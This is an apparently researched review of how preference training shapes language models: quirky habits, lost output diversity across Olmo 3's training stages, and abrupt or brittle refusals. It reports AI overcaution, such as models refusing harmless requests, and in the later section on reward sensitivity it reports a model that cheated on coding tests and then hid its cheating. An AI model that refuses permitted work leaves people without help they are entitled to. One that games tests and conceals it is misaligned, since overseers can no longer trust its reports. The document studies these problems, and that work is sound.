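OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more common in samples with that prompt, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

The exact solution for a round can't produce this, because it treats each prompt separately and doesn't change responses to unrewarded prompts. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one can affect its responses to others. If training triples the odds of a creature word everywhere, a rate of 1% with the Nerdy prompt becomes about 3%, and a rate of 0.01% without it becomes 0.03%. The habit would still look specific to the Nerdy prompt, even though users without that prompt would also see creature words three times as often.

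The habit of mentioning goblins can spread within a single training run, but OpenAI's account also describes a feedback loop that depends on repeated training. Training rewards playful answers, some of which mention creatures. The model then mentions creatures more often in the samples it generates during training, developers reuse some of those samples as SFT data, and the model trained on them becomes even more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", which is direct evidence that the habit had entered the next model's training data.

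The evidence for what happened after that is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't report comparing models trained with and without those examples. In the experiments with planted traits, imitation alone rarely made a trait grow, so it is more likely that the reward increased the habit and the SFT data helped preserve it.

The same search found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also overused, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. This suggests that training had encouraged a type of metaphor, not just two words. One guess in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post from the time, was that models trying to write well without understanding good writing overuse one or two tricks. If so, filtering out "goblin" alone would not have removed the cause, and the models might have started overusing another creature instead.

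### Why the goblins outlived Nerdy

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. GPT-5.5 launched without Nerdy but still used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. The post also quotes the model-comparison site Arena, which plotted how often GPT models used creature words in its own traffic and confirmed the trend. Arena did not instruct the models to avoid these words.

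GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may still have been in use. Retiring the personality from the product did not necessarily remove its reward from training. The habit may therefore have persisted because it was still being rewarded, or it may have continued without the reward. Later models will not help distinguish these explanations, because OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the prompt.

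The releases from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 also weren't simply rounds of preference training. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from human comparisons, or what else changed between the models. The figures are also weak evidence about diversity. Mentioning goblins in a few more answers per thousand would barely change an embedding distance, and an unusual word can raise a distinct n-gram score at first. A developer who tracked only those measures would probably have missed the habit, which was discovered because people read the answers and OpenAI then counted particular words.

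Training GPT-5.5 twice more, once without the Nerdy reward and once without creature words in the SFT data, would help to show why the model kept mentioning goblins. If the version trained without the reward still used more creature words than GPT-5.4, the reused data would be the most likely cause.

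## Where Olmo 3 loses diversity between stages

The Allen Institute for AI released the training data and a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from every stage of Olmo 3's training. Karouzos and colleagues used these releases to find where the model loses diversity. They took 13 checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, and sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, ranging from school arithmetic to short stories and contested topics.

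Olmo 3's developers ran SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (RL) once each, so the model didn't go through repeated preference rounds. The DPO stage also differs from a round as defined earlier, because most of the comparisons were between other models' answers. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) usually paired an answer from Qwen3 32B, a capable open model, with a worse one from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B. The study can't show what a second round would do, but it shows how much narrowing can come from stages other than preference training.

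### Three routes from one base model

Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before answering, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both went through all three stages. The developers trained the six RL-Zero models with RL straight from the base model, skipping SFT and DPO. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning from Think's outputs and compared only the final answers.

The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

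| Model | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model amounted to about 3.4 different ones, compared with about 1.8 for 16 answers from either finished model. Most of the Think model's drop came from stages other than preference training, which a comparison of only the base and finished models would not show.

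SFT may not be the original cause of the lost diversity. At this stage, Olmo 3 was trained mainly to imitate other companies' finished models, including DeepSeek R1, which had already been through RL. If those models gave a narrow range of answers, SFT would have taught Olmo 3 to do the same.

### Two teachers or a broader mixture

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct at SFT to the breadth of their data. They trace Think's roughly 2.3 million examples to two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from more varied sources and included conversations in which a model calls outside software. Two teachers with similar training are unlikely to cover the range of views people hold on a contested topic. On PRISM, a set of prompts about such topics, Think lost 75% of the base model's diversity at SFT.

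Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on up to 16 different answers to many maths and coding prompts, but QwQ-32B wrote most of them. A student model that copied all 16 perfectly would be only as varied as QwQ-32B on those prompts.

The comparison is also less direct than it looks in the table, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its SFT, not from the base model. That model had already lost 62 points, and Instruct's SFT restored 24 of them. Diversity rose on 13 of the 15 tasks, and the median recovery was 40% of the loss. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, embedding distance rose from 0.12 to 0.33, close to the base model's 0.35.

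So a narrowed model can become more varied again. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, damaged policies failed to recover when RL continued from their weights, partly because RL can only reinforce answers the policy still produces. SFT doesn't have this limitation because its examples come from outside the model.

However, some of the recovered variety was unwelcome. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, embedding distance rose from 0.08 to 0.22, but the share of summaries that an AI judge preferred to the reference fell from 97% to 20%. The maths results are more encouraging because, although accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92% to 73%, variety also rose among the correct answers, from 0.060 to 0.098.

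It is also unclear whether additional teachers caused the recovery. Karouzos and colleagues list GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among Instruct's sources, but Ettinger and colleagues report replacing the older models' answers with new ones from GPT-4.1. The prompts also changed, and the new examples did not include reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that retraining a narrowed model may itself have effects.

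They tested whether reasoning before answering was responsible by making the Think models skip it. Accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points on six tasks with checkable answers. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, but their own figures show it rising for summaries. On Reddit posts, embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and it also rose substantially on both sets of news articles. The judge rated these summaries much lower, so the extra variety may have been mostly bad writing. On most other tasks the answers stayed about as narrow as before, which supports their view that training had narrowed the model itself.

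### Why DPO took more from Instruct

DPO removed 23 points of diversity from Instruct and only 4 from Think. Karouzos and colleagues argue that Think had little diversity left to remove. The results for individual tasks support this. SFT left Instruct with most of its diversity on TruthfulQA and on CRUXEval, a test of predicting what a program will output. DPO then removed 48 points on TruthfulQA and 63 on CRUXEval. On HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions, SFT had removed 73 points and DPO removed only 4 more.

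The explanation works only if diversity rarely falls below some floor. Think had 38% of the base model's diversity when DPO began and lost about a tenth of that, while Instruct had 62% and lost more than a third of that. If DPO removed a fixed proportion of whatever diversity remained, the two proportions would match. They fit better if both models were falling towards a floor at about a third of the base model's diversity, which Think had almost reached before DPO.

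Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that DPO has little effect once a model has narrowed, because the preferred and rejected answers are both close to the model's usual answer. That would make sense if Olmo had written the answers, but Qwen models wrote most of them, and those answers did not become more alike when Olmo narrowed.

The preference data may have mattered too. Instruct trained on about 260,000 pairs and Think on 200,000. Instruct's pairs contained no reasoning, and some came from longer conversations or from a GPT model's rankings. Ettinger and colleagues wanted concise answers, so they also filtered Instruct's chat pairs to those whose two answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. Concise answers have less room to differ, so this choice could account for some of the lost diversity.

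### What RL added and removed

The last stage, RL, slightly increased Think's diversity and slightly reduced Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues again attribute the difference to where the models started, with Think's diversity already at its floor and the model free to explore. They treat the RL stage as the same for both models, but Ettinger and colleagues used about 105,000 prompts for Think and 172,000 generally easier ones for Instruct. Between a fifth and a third of the prompts were general chat, which a language model scored, so not every reward was a check against a known answer. The developers used no KL penalty for either model.

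Diversity on single tasks can swing widely in ways that don't show in the averages. Instruct's diversity on GSM8K rose by 21 points during DPO and then fell by 37 during RL, probably because rewarding only the right answer favoured the most common way of reaching it.

RL-Zero's 93% is not strong evidence that RL alone preserves variety, because most of these models had barely changed on the tasks in question, and a model that has learned little would be expected to lose little variety. The base model solved 56% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, and the RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61%. On stories, a judge preferred the RL-Zero models to the base model about half the time.

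The cases where RL-Zero did learn something are more informative, and diversity did not change the same way in all of them. One model trained on code scored 67% on HumanEval, up from the base model's 2%. Its programs were slightly more varied overall than the base model's (an embedding distance of 0.44 against 0.41), but its correct programs were less varied (0.07 against 0.12). A model trained to follow instructions improved from 45% to 60% on IFEval, which tests checkable requirements such as a word limit, and its answers became more varied, even among the correct ones.

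### More varied words for more similar stories

On creative writing, the finished models used more varied wording but told more similar stories. Karouzos and colleagues found that length-corrected distinct n-grams, their measure of variety in wording, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think. Embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and the Vendi score from 6.9 to 2.6.

Stories can share few phrases and still have much the same plot, like Tevet and Berant's replies that all amounted to "nothing". Repetition lowers the n-gram score whether it occurs within a story or between stories. If stories about a war, a divorce and a talking dog each keep repeating a sentence, they could therefore score lower than 16 differently worded stories about a lighthouse keeper who finds an old letter.

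The base model may have repeated itself in this way, particularly because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely words even more likely. At a temperature of 1.0, its wording score on stories rose from 0.23 to 0.36, while embedding distance, which reflects differences in ideas, rose only from 0.54 to 0.59.

A third measure suggests that the stories had not become identical. Karouzos and colleagues used another model to judge whether pairs of outputs agreed with or contradicted each other. On average, Think's stories still contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed. For example, the keeper might burn the letter in one story and answer it in another, a difference that matters to a reader but may hardly change an embedding.

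The finished models' stories were more alike but also much better written, at least according to an AI judge, which rated them above the base model's in 97% of comparisons. This helps someone who wants one good story, but might not help a magazine that wants sixteen different ones.

### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones

A model's answers can become less varied because it makes fewer mistakes. If a model gives eight correct answers to a maths problem and eight wrong ones, replacing the wrong ones with more of the same correct ones reduces variety without removing any useful method. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance on six tasks, once over all 16 answers and once over the correct ones alone.

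The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column divides the drop in diversity among correct answers by the drop among all answers, so a high ratio means that most of the loss came from less varied correct answers rather than from fewer wrong ones.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Share that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
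| MATH, algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues give somewhat different shares in their text: 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for maths, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. The MBPP figure matters most, because 38% would mean that most of the loss on those short Python tasks came from removing errors, while their table implies that most of it did not, for both Think and Instruct.

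Their measure of program structure also suggests real narrowing on MBPP. It compares the building blocks of working programs, such as loops and conditions, and ranges from 0 for identical structures to 1 for completely different ones. On MBPP it fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval it was 0.59 in both the base model and Instruct, and 0.53 in Think.

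HumanEval, however, is a poor test of narrowing. The base model solved only about 23 of the 164 problems (14%) at least once in 16 attempts. Comparing correct answers requires at least two per problem, so the base model's score reflects only a few problems that were easy for it, while Instruct's score covers nearly all 164. The geometry results have the same limitation to a lesser extent.

### Whether the models can still find the answer

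The models' correct answers became less varied, but this rarely stopped the models from solving a problem. With 16 attempts per problem, the base model and both finished models, Think and Instruct, each solved about 95% of GSM8K. On geometry problems, Think solved 60% and Instruct 63%, compared with 50% for the base model.

TruthfulQA was an exception. The base model gave a correct answer at least once in 16 attempts on 29% of questions, while Think and Instruct did so on 19% and 20%. Both finished models therefore lost coverage on questions that have a popular wrong answer. Taking the most common of the 16 answers also slightly lowered their accuracy, because that answer was often the misconception.

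On maths, majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers, helps only if the attempts differ enough for some to make up for errors in others. Voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but Think stayed at 93%. Think had few errors to correct, so a fairer comparison is between models with equal accuracy. On algebra, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both solved 49% of problems at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think without its reasoning.

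Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO could improve coverage on hard problems. On AIME, a math competition for strong high-school students, the Think model had lower entropy after DPO but solved more problems at every number of attempts up to 32. Training the model only to imitate the preferred answers made it worse on every benchmark tested. The gain must therefore have come from the contrast with the bad answers, which agrees with Geng and colleagues' finding that DPO can improve a model beyond the quality of its training examples.

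### Counting only the good answers

When Shypula and colleagues took quality into account, they found preference-tuned models more varied than SFT models on both stories and code. Their story prompts came from the same collection that Karouzos and colleagues used, so the two studies seem to disagree.

For two stories $g$ and $g'$, they calculate

$$d(g,g') = V(g)\,V(g')\,\big(1 - \mathrm{Sim}(g,g')\big),$$

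where $V$ is a judge's rating of quality and $\mathrm{Sim}$ its rating of similarity, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a base model's stories have a quality of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.2, and a tuned model's have a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.6. The base model scores 0.13 and the tuned model 0.26. The tuned model's stories are half as different from each other, but it scores twice as high because doubling the quality multiplies the score by four. Karouzos and colleagues' results fit this pattern, with better stories that resemble each other more. The disagreement is mostly about how much quality should count.

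For code, RL models scored about 2.5 standard deviations higher than SFT models. DPO models scored only slightly higher than SFT models, and the difference was not statistically significant. The working programs from RL models were about 3 standard deviations less varied than those from SFT models.

Part of the code result may also depend on the scoring. The pairwise version of the measure counts a working program and a broken one as different, so a model that wrote 16 copies of one working program and 16 broken programs would score 0.52 out of 1, even though it produced only one distinct working program.

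The tasks differ as well. Shypula and colleagues' coding prompts described an input and let the model write any program that used it, so each extra working program could do something new. In GSM8K, every correct solution reaches the same number, so only the method can vary. Think gave about 15 correct answers out of 16 there, compared with 8.5 for the base model, but its correct answers amounted to only 1.3 different ones, compared with the base model's 1.7.

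Shypula and colleagues tested Llama and Tülu models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, a broader range than the Olmo study covered. They included Meta's chat models, which went through five or six rounds of preference training, but compared them only with base models to avoid mixing different developers' methods. Their comparison between SFT and RL uses only three Tülu models that had been through a sequence of stages, so it doesn't test the effect of repeated rounds either.

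### One model family at a low temperature

Karouzos and colleagues studied only released models, so each path through the stages is a single training run, and no comparison changes only the data. They claim only that diversity "co-varies" with the data. To test the explanation directly, researchers could start two separate runs from the base model with the same prompts, using responses from two teachers in one run and from ten in the other.

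Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 could also have affected the results, but probably not enough to overturn them. Raising the temperature to 1.0, with a slightly different setting for excluding unlikely words, increased the base model's average embedding distance from 0.32 to 0.37. This check covered only the base model, and the finished models might respond more or less strongly.

An independent study of the previous generation, OLMo 2, did sample every stage at a temperature of 1.0. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) drew ten answers to each prompt and used another language model to measure how predictable each answer was from the ones before it. The more repetitive the set, the easier the later answers are to predict. The score multiplies the unpredictability that remains after the earlier answers by a measure of how plausible the answers are, so that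 random text doesn't score highly.

On everyday instructions, the score fell from 0.48 in the base model to 0.33 after SFT, 0.29 after DPO and 0.28 after RL. SFT again accounted for most of the loss, about three-quarters on these instructions and a little under two-thirds on prompts chosen to invite varied answers. The researchers cut the answers to equal lengths and dropped 111 of their 300 prompts because some answers were too short, so the result covers mainly prompts with longer replies. The result makes low temperature an unlikely explanation for the large drop at SFT. But the same institute built both generations with similar methods, and both studies used 7-billion-parameter models, so the agreement is weaker evidence about larger models or other developers' training.

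## Whether preference training makes refusals and other choices abrupt

Repeated rounds might also make a model's choices too abrupt, since in the idealised model the boundary between helping and refusing gets steeper with every round. To test this on a real model, researchers would need requests graded from plainly harmless, such as asking which cleaning products are unsafe to store together, to plainly harmful, such as asking for help poisoning a flatmate with them. After every round, they would put each request in several wordings, sample many responses to each wording, and record how often the model refused. If they plotted the refusal rate against the harmfulness of the request, the curve's slope would measure how steep the boundary was and its midpoint would mark where the boundary lay. Differences in refusal rate between wordings of the same request would measure how brittle the model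 was.

No published study appears to have tested whether repeated rounds of preference training make refusals and other choices abrupt. The existing evidence is indirect and consists of refusal rates before and after a single round, tests of finished models, and developers' accounts of their own programmes.

### What refusal rates can measure

*RefusalBench* (2025) has the nearest design, but it grades flaws in source material instead of harm. Models answer questions from supplied text, and the researchers introduce problems of low, medium or high severity that should make a model decline. Every model refused more often as severity rose, with the largest increase, an average of 47 percentage points, between low and medium. On one set of questions, GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the time at low severity and o4-mini 17.8%, but their rates were similar at high severity.

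Three levels are too few to measure a slope. A model that switched suddenly between low and medium could show the same 47-point rise as one that changed gradually. The curves also come from finished models, so they can't show the effect of any one training stage.

Most safety tests have only two groups of prompts, harmful and harmless. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, gets two numbers out of them. In the version used by *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), with $H$ as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $F$ as the share of harmless ones,

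$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\big],$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The separation, $d'$, is how well refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The threshold, $c$, is how much it takes to make the model refuse. For example, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a separation of 2.56. So does a model that refuses 97% and 25%, but its threshold is lower.

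Some changes to the input mainly affect the threshold. System prompts do this, as the paper's title indicates. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an irrelevant change can do it too, which is a clear case of brittleness.

Neither number measures steepness directly. Suppose one model refuses every harmful request 80% of the time, while another always refuses 80% of the requests and never refuses the rest. With one response per request, both score about 80%. The first model's choice varies when the same request is repeated, while the second's stays the same, though it may depend on wording. Distinguishing the two requires sampling several responses to each request.

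### Early evidence from Anthropic and Meta

In Anthropic's 2022 programme, Bai and colleagues found that some early RLHF policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. They concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. Refusing outright is enough to score well on a harmful prompt, and it is easier to learn than giving a useful answer. These policies had the boundary between answering and refusing in the wrong place, but the finding doesn't show whether they switched abruptly from one to the other.

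Meta tracked safety across successive versions of Llama 2-Chat. More than 350 people tried to provoke responses that broke its safety rules. On the model with 7 billion parameters, the number of successful prompts per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several cycles of testing and retraining. On average, each new version resisted 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier rounds of testing.

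This is one of the few safety measurements that a developer repeated across versions, and the results improved. They may have improved because the model became better at recognising harm, because it refused more requests of every kind, or because the testers ran short of ideas. Meta also trained the model on data from the exercises, so its resistance to the old prompts is weak evidence that it would resist new ones.

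In a separate experiment, Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and trained six variants of the model with between none and all of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. More safety data made false refusals, meaning refusals of legitimate requests, more common. On ordinary prompts, they rose from one to eight in about 16,000. On 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked risky, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas crack, the rate rose from 15% to 27%. We would expect this difference if the added safety data had moved the boundary between answering and refusing, since only requests close to the boundary should get a different response.

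In one of Meta's examples, responses shifted toward refusal in stages as the share of safety data increased. When someone asks for spicy jokes for a comedy roast, the model with no safety data supplies insults about stupidity and laziness. With 10% of the data, it gives a milder joke and a reminder not to hurt anyone. With 25%, it first refuses but then offers some gentle jokes, and with 50% it offers none. A test that recorded only "refused" or "complied" would miss the responses in between. However, the variants differed in the amount of data, not the number of training rounds, and Meta picked the example.

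### Refusals before and after DPO

More recent studies compare models immediately before and after one round of preference training. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) gives refusal rates for five models before safety training, after SFT and after DPO. The last column of the table shows $d'$ calculated from those rates.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Separation ($d'$) |
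|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 19.4%, 16.5%, 16.3% | 86.2%, 92.3%, 88.1% | 2.0, 2.4, 2.2 |
| Fanar (DPO rates estimated) | 28.8%, 14.0%, 29.7% | 74.7%, 90.0%, 97.5% | 1.2, 2.4, 2.5 |
| Llama | 10.6%, 22.0%, 31.3% | 79.6%, 92.8%, 96.2% | 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 |
| Qwen 3B | 9.5%, 22.6%, 17.9% | 71.1%, 92.8%, 86.1% | 1.9, 2.2, 2.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 8.3%, 18.6%, 13.7% | 69.9%, 92.4%, 89.5% | 1.9, 2.3, 2.3 |

SFT increased the separation in every model. DPO then changed it by less than 0.25 in either direction but moved the threshold considerably. Llama refused more of everything after DPO, while both Qwen models refused less. The small change in separation suggests that DPO didn't make the boundary much steeper, unless it also made the models more sensitive to wording. The comparison isn't exact. The SFT rates are all round figures, unlike most of the others, so the researchers may have tested that stage on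 different prompts.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports a more encouraging result in Hausa. DPO after SFT lowered false refusals to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test. The model may have become better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Alternatively, its threshold for refusing may have risen, but the harmful prompts were all so far above it that the model still refused them. Testing the model on some less obvious harmful requests would help distinguish these explanations.

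Models that score alike before DPO can respond to it differently. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that had seen different data at the end of pretraining. After SFT, the versions refused harmful requests at rates within a few points of one another. After the same DPO recipe, their refusal rates differed more, and the F-statistic, which compares the variation between versions with the variation between repeat runs of the same version, rose from 3.3 to 16.4. So even if one model's refusal boundary sharpened over several rounds, another model with the same starting scores and the same training might behave differently.

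### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Testing how steep the boundary is requires prompts close to it, and these are hard to find by chance. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, searched for them using the internal state of the model under test. They had another language model write harmful prompts in twelve categories and seven languages, then rewrite each one as five harmless prompts that still sounded risky. They filtered out any that were still harmful and, from the rest, chose a small set that several models had refused as reference points.

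They then recorded the model's internal state at the end of each prompt, which is a long list of numbers, and reduced it to its main directions of variation. Call the result $g(x)$ for prompt $x$. If $v$ is the direction from the average harmful prompt to the average refused but harmless one, scaled to length one, a new candidate scores

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\big(g(x) - g_{\text{harm}}\big) \cdot v}{\lVert g(x) - g_{\text{harm}} \rVert},$$

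where $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the reference point for harmful prompts. The score is highest when the candidate lies in the same direction from the harmful prompts as the known false refusals do. Pan and colleagues kept the 100 highest-scoring prompts for each category and language, 8,400 in all.

In English, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters refused 6% of the unselected prompts and 61% of the selected ones. Refusal rates for the two larger Llama 2 models rose from about 6% to between 33% and 36%. Rates for three smaller models that imitate DeepSeek R1 barely changed, from 1% to 5% before selection to 2% to 9% after. All these models were used to help choose the reference points, which probably explains some of the rise for Llama 2 but makes the DeepSeek result more striking.

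Pan and colleagues say the selected prompts lie near the safety boundary, and their plots support this. But the score measures only direction, so a prompt well beyond the boundary could score as highly as one right beside it. The models also answered at a temperature of zero, which normally gives the same response to a prompt every time. The refusal rates therefore show how many prompts fall on the wrong side, but not how quickly the probability of refusing changes across the boundary.

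They next ran a round of DPO on 2,400 selected prompts, using GPT-4o's response as the preferred one and the model's own as the rejected one. On the new benchmark, Llama 2's refusal rate fell from 32.6% to 31.8% and Qwen2.5's from 25.4% to 23.9%. DPO on randomly chosen prompts lowered the rates slightly less, to 32.3% and 24.7%. These effects are small for training aimed directly at the problem. Because the comparison covers only harmless prompts, it can't show whether the models became better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones or just refused a little less.

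### The same request, asked again or in other words

Repeated rounds of preference training do not seem to make every decision all-or-nothing, because a model that has been through many of them can still respond inconsistently to the same request. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained in six rounds, on 876 harmful prompts, each under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. A judge model classed each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The class changed at least once for 32% of the prompts.

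A model that refuses a request 95% of the time still has a 64% chance of doing something else at least once in 20 tries, so a single change is weak evidence of instability. By the study's stricter measure, 14% of prompts were substantially unstable. With a different model as judge, the 32% figure was 27%. Even so, many decisions evidently remained uncertain after six rounds. Testing Meta's earlier versions in the same way would show whether the uncertain range had been shrinking.

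Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, report that OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a firework material from a distance but flatly refused a slightly more suspicious-sounding request for the same details. They attribute this to training that teaches a model to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse. If they are right, the brittleness comes from the choice of reward, and a single round of training could produce it.

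Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, rewards a response with the product of its helpfulness $h$ and its safety $s$, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a full answer to a borderline question has $h = 1$ and $s = 0.3$, a general overview has $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$, and a flat refusal has $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$. The rewards are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the overview earns the most. If a more innocent wording of the question raised the full answer's safety to 0.5, the overview would still earn the most. If that safety rose above 0.6, the full answer would earn more, but the model would then be moving from an overview to a full answer, which is a smaller jump than from a refusal.

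Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI compared the new method with refusal training on models that were otherwise alike, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new method gave safer responses when a request could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and was about as safe on other requests. On malicious requests, its safe responses scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, because it explained risks or suggested alternatives. Outside reviewers judged 90% of its responses safe, against 87% for the model with refusal training. The researchers did not measure whether paraphrases of a request got the same treatment, so the expected gain in consistency is still a prediction.

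The effect of wording also depends on the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) examines false refusals when a prompt asks a model to respond as a particular kind of person. When judging whether text was offensive, several models refused more often if the prompt let them respond freely than if it required an answer. With the freer wording, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters refused 74% of the time and Gemma 2 with 9 billion refused 40%. Wording made little or no difference when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. This fits the toy model, in which rewording changes a decision only when the request is already close to the boundary.

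Outside refusals, rewording can cause large changes in accuracy. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews research in which formats with the same meaning produced scores up to 76 points apart. For Llama 2-Chat with 70 billion parameters, the gap between the best and worst prompt was 45 points. RLHF didn't make that model robust to wording, but the figure doesn't show whether it made the model more or less sensitive. Findings on model size are mixed. Scores varied slightly more between prompts in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat than in the 7-billion one, but another study found that larger models are generally more stable.

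*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) tested the same model before and after SFT on a fixed set of paraphrased instructions. Testing only the finished model wouldn't show whether training had reduced its sensitivity. The same comparison is needed for preference training. No such study seems to exist, although a developer who saves the model after each round could easily run one.

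### When a small change in reward switches the policy

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses a different kind of abruptness, in which a slight change in the reward can cause a large change in the optimal policy. Suppose a prompt has two answers that both earn a reward of 1, and training has no penalty for favouring one of them. Any mixture of the two is optimal, including always giving the first. If the second answer's reward then rises by 0.001, the only optimal policy is always to give the second, so a policy that always gave the first would have to switch completely to remain optimal.

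The proof treats writing as a series of choices, one token at a time. The value of a choice is its immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the best continuation, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. Xu shows that if no reward changes by more than $\delta$, no value changes by more than $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The values are therefore stable, but the policy may not be, because it selects whichever choice has the highest value. Small changes in reward cause no jump while one choice remains clearly the best, but when two choices tie for best, an arbitrarily small change can make either one the sole winner.

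Entropy regularisation removes the cliff by adding a bonus for spreading probability over several choices. If $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus, the best policy gives each choice a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is its value. For two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, trained on rewards that differ by at most $\delta$, Xu proves that

$$d_{\text{TV}}(\pi_1, \pi_2) \le \frac{\delta}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}.$$

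The left-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies assign to any set of choices. In the two-answer example, with $\alpha$ at 0.1 and only one choice to make (so $\gamma = 0$), the extra 0.001 raises the probability of the second answer from 50% to 50.25%, while the limit allows a shift of half a percentage point. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the limit is a hundred times larger. The smoothing also makes the model give inferior answers more often.

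A KL penalty smooths the switch in a similar way, with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$. Repeated rounds of training with an updated reference model weaken this smoothing because they act like a smaller $\beta$.

Like the instability that Zhao and colleagues found, this sensitivity to reward is distinct from brittleness, but it can make a model brittle if the reward model scores the same request inconsistently in different wordings, because training magnifies the inconsistency. Suppose the reward model scores helping 0.02 points higher than refusing in one wording and 0.02 points lower in another. With no penalty, the best policy always helps with the first and always refuses the second. With beta at 0.1 and a model that starts out undecided, the model helps 55% of the time with the first wording and 45% with the second after one round. After five rounds, with the reference updated each round,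 it helps 73% of the time with the first and 27% with the second.

The practical cases that Xu reviews are weaker evidence than the theorem. In one, a model that had been cheating on coding tests learned to hide its cheating after researchers penalised visible signs of it. In another, a model learned to keep to a requested length because it lost 0.0003 points for each token above or below the target. An answer 1,000 tokens off target would therefore lose 0.3 points, when a correct answer earned 1. A reward change that large could change behaviour a lot even if behaviour responds smoothly to reward. Xu acknowledges that the size of the reward change in the cheating case is unknown.

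### Confidence before and after training

Abruptness should also affect a model's confidence in its answers. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it assigns an answer a 70% probability. An overconfident model's probabilities move towards 0 or 1 faster than the evidence justifies.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report is the usual evidence that RLHF causes overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it and concludes that base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse, even when accuracy improves. But this conclusion groups instruction tuning, which trains by imitation, with RLHF, which trains on preferences, and the two can have opposite effects.

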